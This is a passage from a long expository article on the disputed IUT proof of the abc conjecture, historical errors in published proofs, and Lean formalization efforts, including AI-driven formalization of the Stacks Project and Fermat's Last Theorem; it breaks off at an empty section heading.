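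A proof of the abc conjecture would settle many other questions about whole numbers. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so zⁿ is greater than the radical to the power 4/3. The abc conjecture implies that this can happen only finitely many times. This result is slightly weaker than Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out all such solutions. (The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* says that abc provides an immediate proof of Fermat, but this form of the conjecture gives no limit on the size of the exceptions.) *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) lists consequences of abc that include Faltings's theorem and Roth's theorem, which are already proved, and the Fermat–Catalan conjecture, which allows three different exponents and is still open.

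### Eight years from preprint to acceptance

In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers on his website that set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and derive the abc conjecture from it. He was already well known for work in anabelian geometry, which tries to reconstruct a geometric object from its symmetries, so many mathematicians assumed that the proof was right and that they only had to learn the theory.

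Mathematicians found Mochizuki's papers very hard to read. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by brief proofs stating that the claim follows from the definitions. The abstract of *Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory III* explains "multiradial algorithms" as algorithms that make sense from the point of view of an "alien arithmetic holomorphic structure". In his defence, Mochizuki points out in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) that mathematicians normally write research papers for a narrow circle of experts.

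Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not help much. Kiran Kedlaya lectured at one in Oxford, and his slides, *The étale theta function*, describe an earlier argument by Bogomolov and Zhang as a prototype for IUT, so outsiders could recognize parts of the strategy. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) says that Mochizuki refused to attend the workshops and clarified little. Mochizuki says that he and his colleagues made intensive efforts to explain his work by email, in person and at workshops, mostly without success.

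Some readers did get as far as the third paper. After Brian Conrad wrote about the Oxford meeting in December 2015, three people independently emailed him to say there was a gap at Corollary 3.12. Conrad mentioned these emails publicly in December 2017, when Peter Scholze, a number theorist at Bonn, commented on Frank Calegari's blog that the proof of the same corollary had a gap. Because these people raised the same objection separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had copied one another's doubts.

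Scholze and Jakob Stix, of Frankfurt, went to Kyoto and discussed the corollary with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi from 15 to 20 March 2018. The two sides did not reach agreement. Scholze and Stix then released a short manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, and Mochizuki released replies.

In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, had accepted the papers. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, but the other editors said he had recused himself from the decision. According to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*, Masaki Kashiwara, who headed the team that examined the theory, said at the press conference that its many new notions had been hard to understand. Scholze told Kyodo News that his position was unchanged. The papers were published in 2021, although some reports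 had described the acceptance as publication. The entry for *Inter-universal Teichmüller theory. IV* gives the date as 6 March.

The referees' approval of Mochizuki's argument changed few minds, and nobody has written a version that convinces mathematicians outside his circle. Perelman convinced other specialists without a journal's approval because they could write out his argument for themselves.

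### How the argument is meant to work

Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) gives a simplified version of his strategy. It uses two copies of the whole numbers, left and right, and matches each number x on the right with xᴺ on the left, where N is a fixed whole number of at least 2. The two sides share multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but each has its own addition, because the matching does not preserve sums. With N = 2, for example, the true sum 1 + 1 = 2 on the right would become 1 + 1 = 4 on the left.

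The height of a number is its logarithm, so if x has height h, the matching number xᴺ has height Nh. Suppose one could describe the number on the left using only what both sides share, and show that the matching changes its height by no more than a small error C. Then

Nh ≤ h + C, and so h ≤ C/(N − 1).

Comparing a height with a multiple of itself would have limited the height. With N = 10 and C = 18, for example, the height could not be more than 2.

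This seems hopeless for ordinary whole numbers, as Mochizuki acknowledges. In IUT, the height belongs to an elliptic curve, such as y² = x(x − a)(x + b), which can be written for any sum a + b = c. The error depends on the primes that divide a, b and c, so a limit on the height becomes a limit on c in terms of the radical. The left and right copies become what Mochizuki calls Hodge theaters, arranged in an infinite grid. He describes them in *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory IV* as "miniature models of conventional scheme theory". Scheme theory is the standard language of modern algebraic geometry.

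Theorem 3.11 in the third paper describes an algorithm that expresses the left-hand object, called the theta-pilot, in terms that both sides share, though with some blurring. Corollary 3.12 compares the size of the result with that of the original object, the q-pilot, to get the inequality that the rest of the proof needs. Kirti Joshi, an American number theorist who later tried to rebuild the theory, considers the corollary the key result behind the strategy (Joshi 2023, *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II*).

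### The copies of the real numbers

Scholze and Stix object to the comparison in Corollary 3.12. Heights are real numbers, and the theory uses many copies of the real numbers. Comparing heights from different copies requires specifying which numbers correspond. Scholze and Stix simplified the theory and identified all the copies with one another, but the identifications were inconsistent, because following them around a loop multiplies a number by some factor. Building that factor into the inequality makes the identifications consistent, but then the inequality has no content.

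Mathematicians in the LANA project, which set out to check IUT with Lean, examined this argument in 2026. According to their report, which a reader quotes at length in the comments on Woit (2026), *Various and Sundry*, the factor is on the order of ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number fixed at the start of the construction. The mathematicians agree that an inequality weakened by that much could not prove the abc conjecture.

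In the simplified version, the factor is N. The problem is like a confusion of units. A distance of 5 kilometres is also 5,000 metres, but that doesn't make 5 and 5,000 nearly equal. Once both sides are in the same units, Nh ≤ h + C becomes h ≤ h + C, which is true for every height h and so gives no bound on it.

Mochizuki does not dispute that the identifications are inconsistent with each other, but he denies that they are part of his theory. Each theater in his grid has a label (n, m) that gives its position, and he says that Scholze and Stix reach their conclusion by dropping these labels. He compares this to declaring that 2 and 3 are the same number. Since 1 + 2 = 3, we could then replace the 2 with a 3 and get 1 + 3 = 3, which is absurd, but the error would come from identifying 2 with 3, not from addition.

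The example shows that wrongly treating distinct objects as the same can produce nonsense even in a sound theory, but it gives no reason to think that Corollary 3.12 follows when the labels are kept. To show that it does, Mochizuki has to state exactly how a height under one label compares with a height under another, and prove it.

Scholze and Stix claim that Mochizuki has not justified the step to Corollary 3.12. They also make the much stronger claim that no argument of this kind could justify it. Scholze made the stronger claim in a 2020 remark, which a commenter quotes under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*: "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work."

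Mochizuki has a reasonable answer to the stronger claim. He points out that the manuscript is unpublished and that in it Scholze and Stix say only that they are confident restoring the omitted details would make no difference. The original argument may still work even if a simplified version fails. He also says that they have not taken up his repeated offers to discuss the matter further. But none of this answers the weaker claim, which is enough to leave the conjecture open, because an author who announces a theorem has to prove it, and readers who find a step missing don't have to show that nobody could supply it.

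### Joshi's attempt

Joshi agrees with Mochizuki's strategy but thinks that parts of the theory still need to be established. He has been working to establish these parts in a series of papers, using his own definitions. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), Joshi claims to prove Corollary 3.12, and in the fourth paper (2024), he claims to prove the abc conjecture. The fourth paper includes a table of the concepts in Mochizuki's theory that need to be established and where in his own papers Joshi says he has established them.

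If Joshi were right, Mochizuki would have been right about the theorem, and Scholze and Stix would have been right that the proof was missing an argument. Mochizuki nevertheless rejected the work harshly. In his 2025 report, he likens a series of preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot. He does not name their author, who is almost certainly Joshi, but says that the author has published nothing in the relevant fields and so cannot count as a professional in them. This objection is about credentials, though Mochizuki had also written a separate report on the preprints in March 2024.

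Critics of IUT have not accepted Joshi's proof either. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia who has blogged about the dispute for years, wrote in July 2026 that nobody had an argument to fill the gap, apart from saying that it was obvious. Joshi had claimed to fill it more than two years earlier.

### Two efforts to use Lean

Mochizuki strongly supports formalization. In his 2025 report he calls it the best and perhaps the only technology available for freeing mathematical truth from "the yoke of social/political dynamics", and he sees no fundamental obstacle to formalizing IUT. But he does not expect it to persuade everyone. If a community firmly believed that Pythagoras's theorem said x² · y² = z², he argues, a formal proof of x² + y² = z² would not change its mind, and its members could even use Lean to show that "Pythagoras's theorem", as they understood it, was false.

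By April 2026 he was describing Lean mainly as a means of communication. He says the logic of IUT is simple, so checking it is not the main point. But when he tells other mathematicians that the logic is simple, they feel insulted or cannot believe that abc follows from something so simple. They won't study the papers in detail until they have some confidence that the theory is correct, and he hopes a formal version will give them that confidence.

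His plan has five stages. The first derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, the second proves Theorem 3.11 from the first two papers, and the others deal with earlier work and the final numerical estimates. In April his group was early in the first stage. It had "skeletal" code for the last portion of the disputed step, starting from an intermediate result he calls "3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. Mochizuki said the code records the logic of this portion in a way nobody can deny. He also said it was not ready for release, so nobody outside the group could test the claim.

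LANA, short for "Lean for anabelian geometry", is a separate project based at the ZEN Mathematics Center, a research institute of a private online university in Japan. According to its announcement (ZEN Mathematics Center, 2026), it aims to build a Lean library of anabelian geometry and to verify IUT. The project started preparing in autumn 2023, began full-scale work in September 2024 and went public on 31 March 2026.

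LANA's membership makes it hard to dismiss as partisan. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, and its members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the formalization of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Kedlaya and Hoshi are core members. Hoshi took part in the 2018 discussions alongside Mochizuki and is also working with him on Mochizuki's own formalization.

For more than a year, the members worked through the theory at workshops and retreats in four countries. They published an interim report on 17 July 2026. ZEN Mathematics Center's *Project LANA Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes it. Many of the members did not understand how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They point to two places where the original papers do not explain enough:

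- The argument calculates the size of the q-pilot in two ways and treats the results as "tautologically equivalent". The papers don't make clear why they are.
- The algorithm has several possible outputs. The papers don't make clear how to identify one of them with the data determined by the input.

LANA suspends judgment on whether the proof has a real gap or its members have not understood the theory well enough.

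### Whose gap is it?

Woit concluded from the report that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one. He also concluded that the journal had published an incomplete proof and that its refereeing had failed. Wolfgang Keller, the commenter who quotes the report, objected that LANA explicitly disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what is wrong with the proof.

The passages he quotes partly support both of them. LANA agrees that Scholze and Stix's diagram is inconsistent and that repairing it would require giving up too much. But in its reading, Mochizuki compares sizes on only one side of the link, so the inconsistency does not by itself make his strategy fail. His argument depends on a compatibility condition, numbered (9-1) in the report. LANA calls the condition "not manifestly false" and says it has no proof of it.

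LANA confirms the weaker criticism but does not accept the stronger one. Woit answered that this made no difference, because Mochizuki, who had told Scholze and Stix that he had another argument in mind, had never given a convincing version of it. Woit seems to be right that no proof exists now. It is less clear whether anyone could still find one. Woit does not think it remotely plausible that the proof is complete and everyone has simply failed to understand it, but he says that this is a non-expert's opinion and that he no longer consults experts, because they told him it was a waste of time.

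### What Lean could settle

Lean cannot check the claim in Mochizuki's paper that two quantities are "tautologically equivalent" until somebody defines them and proves that they are equal. A Lean expert formalizing a textbook can often fill in missing steps, but in IUT the missing step is the subject of the dispute, so Mochizuki or someone else who understands his argument must spell it out. If LANA's members had guessed what he meant and failed, he could have said, as he said of Scholze and Stix, that they had tested a different theory.

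James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed Mochizuki at length, predicted in September 2025 that Lean would not help. He argued that the programmer chooses whether to keep two sets of data distinct or treat them as the same, so each side could write code for its own version and then dispute the other's. Mochizuki quotes this argument and rejects it.

This underestimates what Lean would require. A user can define two copies of the real numbers and keep them apart, but Lean rejects an inequality between a number in one copy and a number in the other until the user supplies a function from one copy to the other. The user must then prove everything the argument assumes about that function. Keeping the labels that distinguish the copies would not avoid the comparison, and removing them would require showing that it is legitimate to do so.

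The final theorem, the abc conjecture, also contains no labels. It is about whole numbers, primes and powers. Unlike the formal statement of the classification, its formal statement takes only a few lines, which any number theorist could learn to read. A complete Lean proof without extra axioms would establish the conjecture, subject to the usual checks on the software, even if nobody understood Hodge theaters.

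A partial formalization would need a closer reading. Mochizuki writes that the essence of the work for IUT is to reorganize the theory into "blackboxes", which is a normal way to divide a large project. But if one of the boxes assumes the compatibility that LANA cannot prove, Lean will accept the corollary and the dispute will remain unresolved. When his group releases its code, the first things to check will be the assumptions written into the theorems. The `#print axioms` command will not list them, because an assumption in a theorem's statement is not an axiom.

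Failure would be harder to interpret, because being unable to prove a theorem in Lean does not show that it is false. A project may stall because a step is wrong, the team has not understood it, or the work runs out of people and money. Mochizuki thinks formalizing the construction could take several years. To refute the corollary, someone would have to prove its negation. To show that it does not follow from Theorem 3.11, they would need an example in which the theorem holds and the corollary fails. Even that would leave the abc conjecture open, since a flawed proof does not make the conjecture false.

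A long failure would still count as evidence, especially if the author was available throughout and people kept getting stuck at the same step. LANA includes one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues and has been in dialogue with Mochizuki, so lack of access cannot explain its members' difficulty with the step. That makes its report more informative than another outsider's complaint that the papers are unreadable.

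### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Most of the field still regards the abc conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Mochizuki regards it as proved and says that other mathematicians have verified IUT countless times. No proof that does not use IUT appears to have won acceptance. Some authors build on IUT, and in 2025 Spektrum reported that a self-taught mathematician claimed to have used it to reduce one of the subject's most complicated proofs to a single page. Such a claim cannot confirm IUT, because it depends on the disputed theory being correct.

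LANA plans to keep talking to Mochizuki as it refines the open points until it can express them in Lean. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician who has worked in Kyoto since 2019, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028. He finds many of the concepts in IUT useful but also wants to bring people together on approaches outside the contested theory. He told Spektrum that the situation has both a technical and a social side. Mochizuki says that what is apparently the same programme will run from April 2027 to March 2028 and include an IUT workshop in spring 2028, with Lean as one of its main topics.

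## How reliable is the literature that new proofs build on?

Mathematicians found the trouble at Corollary 3.12 because many of them wanted to know whether Mochizuki had proved the famous abc conjecture. Most papers get far less attention. Once a journal accepts a paper, other mathematicians cite its results, and a wrong step can remain in the literature for decades. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls mathematicians' reliance on familiar authors and trusted journals a "trust bottleneck".

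### A lemma by a trusted author

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002 for work on motivic cohomology, part of an effort to unify several theories about the solution sets of polynomial equations. Much of this work relied on a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Voevodsky (2014) recalls in his lecture slides, *Univalent Foundations*, that several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own research. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated.

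He found a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. The version of the paper in a book from 2000 still contains the error. The Institute for Advanced Study warns readers about Lemma 4.23 in *Publications*, its list of his work, and refers them to the replacement.

Voevodsky thought this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's interviews support this view, since referees told him that they check newcomers' work more carefully.

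Even when readers find a mistake quickly, repairing it can take years. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a paper that became central to the same field. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which almost all of the paper's claims depended on. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, became public only in 1993.

### Two papers that contradicted each other

Voevodsky's other error was a false theorem, which he and Mikhail Kapranov announced in 1990 and published in full in 1991. It concerns homotopy types, which are shapes considered up to continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid describes a shape by its points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, rules such as (ab)c = a(bc) hold exactly, while in a weak one they hold only up to a further deformation. Kapranov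 and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every shape, which would have made the more complicated weak ones largely unnecessary.

In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that the claim fails for an ordinary sphere. His argument starts from the path that stays at a single point and considers the ways to deform it into itself. There are two ways to combine such deformations, which we can write as a ∘ b and a • b. In a strict structure they obey the rule

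(a ∘ b) • (c ∘ d) = (a • c) ∘ (b • d).

Let e be the deformation that does nothing. Then

a • b = (a ∘ e) • (e ∘ b) = (a • e) ∘ (e • b) = a ∘ b, and

a • b = (e ∘ a) • (b ∘ e) = (e • b) ∘ (a • e) = b ∘ a.

In a strict structure, a ∘ b exactly equals b ∘ a. On an actual sphere, one can only deform a ∘ b into b ∘ a, and the way it deforms helps distinguish the sphere from other shapes. A strict structure loses that information. Simpson wrote that this phenomenon was already well known, and that his contribution was to phrase the argument so that it also covered Kapranov and Voevodsky's construction.

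But Simpson could not say where Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof went wrong. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He later blamed the delay partly on reputation. Other researchers had stopped using the result, but none challenged him or Kapranov.

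It took even longer, 29 years from the original paper's publication, to find the mistake itself. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reported that most people accepted Simpson's conclusion but that it was still unclear where the original proof failed. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced the failure to the claim, made in one sentence of the proof of Lemma 3.4, that a certain sequence of transformations always exists, and gave a counterexample.

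A proof assistant would probably have shortened this dispute, because of the two papers, only Simpson's could have been formalized. A formal proof of Lemma 3.4 would have required constructing the sequence of transformations, and no correct construction exists.

### Why Voevodsky turned to proof assistants

Around 2000, Voevodsky was working on what he called 2-theories, which involved the kind of higher-dimensional mathematics he and Kapranov had hoped to develop. Writing up this work as rigorously as he thought necessary would have taken enormous effort and produced a text hardly anyone could read. He wondered who would catch his mistakes, when mistakes in much simpler arguments had taken years to find. He decided the only long-term solution was to have computers check mathematical reasoning.

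Vladimir Voevodsky could not find a practical proof assistant at the time, and recalled that computer verification was almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians. He also thought the usual foundations of mathematics were unsuitable because they could not directly express statements about the objects he was studying. From 2005 he worked on the ideas behind univalent foundations, in which the basic objects are homotopy types instead of sets. Univalent foundations used the logic behind the proof assistant Coq. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant and, he said, no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

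Deligne found the wrong lemma by reading carefully, though, not by using software. Few authors can find a reader like him who will check every step, while a proof assistant checks everyone's proofs to the same standard.

### A misquoted formula from 1965

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem turned up an error in the work of Norbert Roby. Roby's construction of divided powers underlies crystalline cohomology, one of the tools used in the proof. Antoine Chambert-Loir came across the error while translating the mathematics for the computer, according to a summary of New Scientist's report relayed by Wheeler (2024) in *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*.

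The nth divided power of x behaves like xⁿ/n!, the expression that appears in Taylor series. In many number systems, division by n! is not always possible, but some elements can have divided powers anyway. For example, the system of fractions with odd denominators does not contain 1²/2!, which is 1/2. But if x is 2, the values of xⁿ/n! from n = 1 onwards are 2, 2, 4/3, 2/3, 4/15 and so on, and all of them have odd denominators. The same is true of every multiple of 2, because n! always has fewer factors of 2 than 2ⁿ does.

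In general, a divided power structure is a family of functions γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n!. They are defined on an ideal, a subset like the multiples of 2 in this example. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, list seven rules, including γ₀(x) = 1, γ₁(x) = x and

γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = (m + n)!/(m! n!) · γₘ₊ₙ(x).

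These three imply that n! · γₙ(x) = xⁿ, so γₙ(x) is simply xⁿ/n! wherever division by n! is possible.

Roby wanted to add divided powers to any module M, a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by numbers from some system R. He introduced a new symbol for each divided power of each object in M and imposed only the relations that the rules require. The result is Γ_R(M), the universal divided power algebra. The hard part is defining divided powers for sums and products of these symbols, because one can usually write the same element in several ways, the rules give a formula for each, and somebody has to prove that the formulas agree.

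At one point, Roby's proof replaces the number system R with another system S. In an earlier paper he had correctly proved that

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M),

where S ⊗ M is the module that results from extending M so that its objects can be multiplied by numbers in S. In Lemma 8 of the later paper, he quoted the right-hand side as Γ_S(M), without the "S ⊗", and used this version to construct divided powers.

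A small example shows why the omission matters. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. M has two dimensions over the reals, so S ⊗ M has two complex dimensions, while M has only one. The simplest part of Γ_R(M) is a copy of M, so the two sides of the misquoted formula already differ there.

Experts did not doubt the theory, for good reason. Roby had stated the right formula elsewhere, and Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had published a sketch of a valid proof along the same lines. The theory also did not depend on the one faulty step, since there was another published proof.

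Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández's repair keeps Roby's main idea. They start with polynomials with whole-number coefficients and temporarily allow fractions, so that they can define divided powers as xⁿ/n!. They then show that the results do not need the fractions. Any number system R can be obtained from such polynomials by treating some of them as equal, so the last step is to check that doing this keeps the divided powers consistent. The Lean version is about 900 lines long. In December 2025 it still used one of Roby's other results as an axiom, so the formal proof was not complete.

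Most geometers use this construction as a black box. Berthelot and Ogus summarize it in 15 pages, but the full details take over 100 pages of research. Anyone formalizing it has to go through those details. Lean treats Γ_S(M) and Γ_S(S ⊗ M) as different types, so it would reject the misquoted formula.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, who disputes Mochizuki's proof, also had doubts about one of his own. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the usual setting for the study of continuity, with condensed sets. In July 2019 Scholze spent a week proving that an important part of analysis still works in the new setting. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts that he worked almost entirely in his head. He feared that he could not rebuild the argument after a weekend off, so he finished it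 on the Friday despite a hangover. He did not write it down until November. The proof involved many quantities, and he found it hard to tell how changing one would affect the others.

In December 2020 Scholze asked on Buzzard's blog for help in formalizing the theorem. He wrote that it might be his most important so far, and added, "Better be sure it's correct". Johan Commelin, who led the work, had asked him for this public statement. Commelin worried that he might spend two years on the formalization and then be told that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it, even though Scholze himself was less sure.

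Commelin wrote the formal statement in Lean, divided the proof into lemmas and posted them on a discussion board. About a dozen mathematicians contributed, each choosing parts that suited their expertise, and Scholze answered their questions. On 29 May 2021, less than six months after Scholze's post, Lean verified the part he had doubted most. Verifying the full theorem took until 2022, so Quanta Magazine overstated the result when it reported in 2021 that Lean had shown his work to be "100% correct".

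Scholze said that the experiment had drastically changed his view of what proof assistants could do, and that he now saw no obstacle in principle to formalizing anything. But this team could ask him to explain his argument, and people formalizing older literature often can't ask the author.

### Axiom and the Stacks Project

Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project, an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry, in 2005, and many mathematicians have contributed to it since. In November 2026 Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalized it. Mehta says the original has about 7,654 pages and the formal version about 16 million lines. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works at Axiom, says algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics, so researchers who wanted to check new work in the field with Lean had little to build on.

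Mehta's article is based on the company's account and mentions neither errors in the original text nor an independent check. The 7,654 pages very likely needed some corrections. A list of the changes the agents had to make would be very useful for judging how reliable the literature is.

A few weeks earlier, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* against formalizing everything as fast as possible. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody seriously doubts is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards. By that standard, the value of the Stacks formalization will depend on how much geometers use it. But they undervalue checking itself. Work on formalizing Roby's theorem and the classification of finite simple groups exposed false steps in published proofs, even though hardly anyone had doubted either result.

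### How often are published proofs wrong?

Nobody appears to have measured how reliable this literature is. That would require formalizing a random sample of papers, but people have usually chosen theorems to formalize because they are famous or useful. Chow (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, recalls that in 2014 there seemed to be no convincing case of formalization revealing a significant error in a proof, but by 2020 he knew of two.

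Axiom's work on the classification departs seriously from the published proof in 34 places. That is roughly one departure for every 440 pages, if the original has 15,000 pages, or one for every 15 of its 500 articles. Counting only the 139 papers and books in Axiom's initial plan, it is about one for every four papers or books. The count is Axiom's own, and these papers are unusually long and difficult, so none of these figures gives an error rate for mathematics as a whole.

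The known cases do show how different the consequences of an error can be:

| Work | What was wrong | Time before someone reported it | What happened to the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roby, 1965 | A misquoted formula | Nearly 60 years | True; others had sketched a valid proof |
| Bloch, 1986 | The proof of a lemma | Soon after publication | True; the new proof took 30 pages |
| Walter, 1986 | A key claim in part of the classification | 40 years | True, after a repair |
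| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | The main theorem | About 7 years | False |
| Voevodsky, 1992–93 | A key lemma | About 7 years | True, with a weaker lemma |

Only one of the five main results was false, but we cannot infer from five well-known cases how common that is. An error can do harm even when the main theorem is true, because other authors may cite a false lemma directly.

Formal proofs can inherit such errors if they take published results as axioms. Inc. Russia reports that Axiom took this approach in its later proofs of seven theorems related to the Riemann hypothesis. The code, about 1.33 million lines long, assumes three theorems from the literature, so people still have to check the proofs of those three and whether Axiom stated them correctly.

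## What did it take to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem?

In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalize part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized the whole proof in 11 days. Hardly anyone doubted the theorem by then, so this was mainly a test of whether an AI system could formalize thousands of pages of modern number theory.

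### From a counterexample to a curve

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too narrow to contain. Mathematicians now believe he was mistaken about having a proof. According to Anthropic, a prize of 100,000 marks announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year.

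It is enough to prove the theorem when n is 4 or an odd prime, because a 15th power, for example, is also a 5th power. Fermat dealt with 4 and Leonhard Euler with 3, which leaves the primes from 5 upwards.

Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a prime p. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey studied the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) that this solution would produce. An elliptic curve degenerates at the prime factors of a number called its discriminant. After a suitable choice of a, b and c, the discriminant of the Frey curve is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the number of times each odd prime divides it is a multiple of p. Frey suspected that such an unusual curve could not be modular.

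An elliptic curve is modular if a highly symmetric infinite series, called a modular form, predicts how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime. Take the curve y² + y = x³ − x². Modulo 3, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and four of the nine pairs solve the equation. The matching modular form is

q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + ⋯

Subtracting the number of solutions from the prime gives the coefficient of that power of q:

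| Prime | Solutions | Prime minus solutions | Coefficient in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The same holds for every other prime. Each modular form has a level, and this one has level 11 because 11 is the only prime at which the curve degenerates.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem combines three facts:

- Andrew Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve, one that degenerates only in a mild way, is modular. The Frey curve is semistable, so it has a matching modular form. The level of this form is the product of the primes that divide abc.
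- Kenneth Ribet had already proved that an odd prime can be removed from the level if the number of times it divides the discriminant is a multiple of p. The new form then matches the curve only up to multiples of p. For the Frey curve, this removes every odd prime and leaves level 2.
- No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so the solution cannot exist.

Ribet's theorem also needs a technical condition, which a theorem of Barry Mazur guarantees for the Frey curve.

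### The gap of 1993

To prove that a curve is modular, Wiles started with a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which provides a modular form that matches the curve modulo 3. He then compared two rings, which are systems where one can add and multiply. The ring R describes everything of the right kind that agrees with the curve modulo 3, and the ring T describes the part that comes from modular forms. If R = T, the curve comes from a modular form too. For curves where the prime 3 doesn't work, Wiles switched to 5.

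To prove that R = T, Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a group that measures how much the two rings could differ. When he announced the proof in June 1993, he thought he had found one using a technique called an Euler system. Two months into the checking, the referee Nick Katz asked a question that revealed that the technique did not give the limit. According to Anthropic, Wiles worked on the repair with his former student Richard Taylor and was about to give up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. The repair adds carefully chosen primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes, which make R and T easier to compare.

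The published proof appeared in May 1995 and is 129 pages long, but it relies on a large earlier literature. Buzzard (2026) estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that a full proof would take 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

### Buzzard's plan

Buzzard was a PhD student in the field, under Taylor, when Wiles announced the proof. He turned to formalization in 2017, after he refereed a paper and could not tell whether its argument was rigorous, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*.

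When Kevin Buzzard applied for his grant in 2023, most formalization projects covered no more than a few hundred pages, so he proposed to prove only that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results known in the 1980s. This is roughly equivalent to formalizing the papers of Wiles and Taylor–Wiles without the results they cite. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* assumes Mazur's theorem, among other results. According to the project's page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Taylor planned almost the entire route, a modern variant of the original proof.

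Besides checking the theorem, Buzzard wanted to find out what Lean could do and to add material to it about the Langlands programme, a network of open questions in number theory. He also wanted people to be able to explore the proof interactively.

Buzzard's team, like the sphere-packing team, works from a blueprint that divides the proof into small statements. Software draws the links between these statements as a graph and marks the ones already formalized, so a contributor can pick one lemma without understanding the whole proof. Buzzard's blueprint starts with the main theorem, while most work up to it. The first chapter reduces Fermat's Last Theorem to Mazur's theorem, which the project assumes, and Wiles's theorem, which it has to prove. According to Anthropic, the blueprint for the first phase is 86 pages long.

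By April 2026, Buzzard and his collaborators had proved in Lean that a certain space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, is finite-dimensional. They could have assumed this result, which was known in the 1960s, but Buzzard wanted its main definitions in Mathlib. He had also given lectures that reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s and one modularity lifting theorem, the kind of theorem that turns a partial match into a full one. He planned to prove that theorem informally in three more lectures. His student Andrew Yang had made some progress on the formal version, but most of the formal work remained.

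Buzzard was confident that he would finish this reduction by 2029, but could not see how anyone would formalize the whole proof by then. He thought definitions were the obstacle. AI systems had formalized long proofs about simple objects such as graphs and spheres, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses complicated objects that were not in Mathlib. When he asked an AI system to define one of them, Hilbert modular forms, its first two attempts were wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged anyone who disagreed to autoformalize Mazur's theorem, which has a 150-page proof, and to define a difficult family of spaces that he said every known proof needs.

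### Why the first attempts failed

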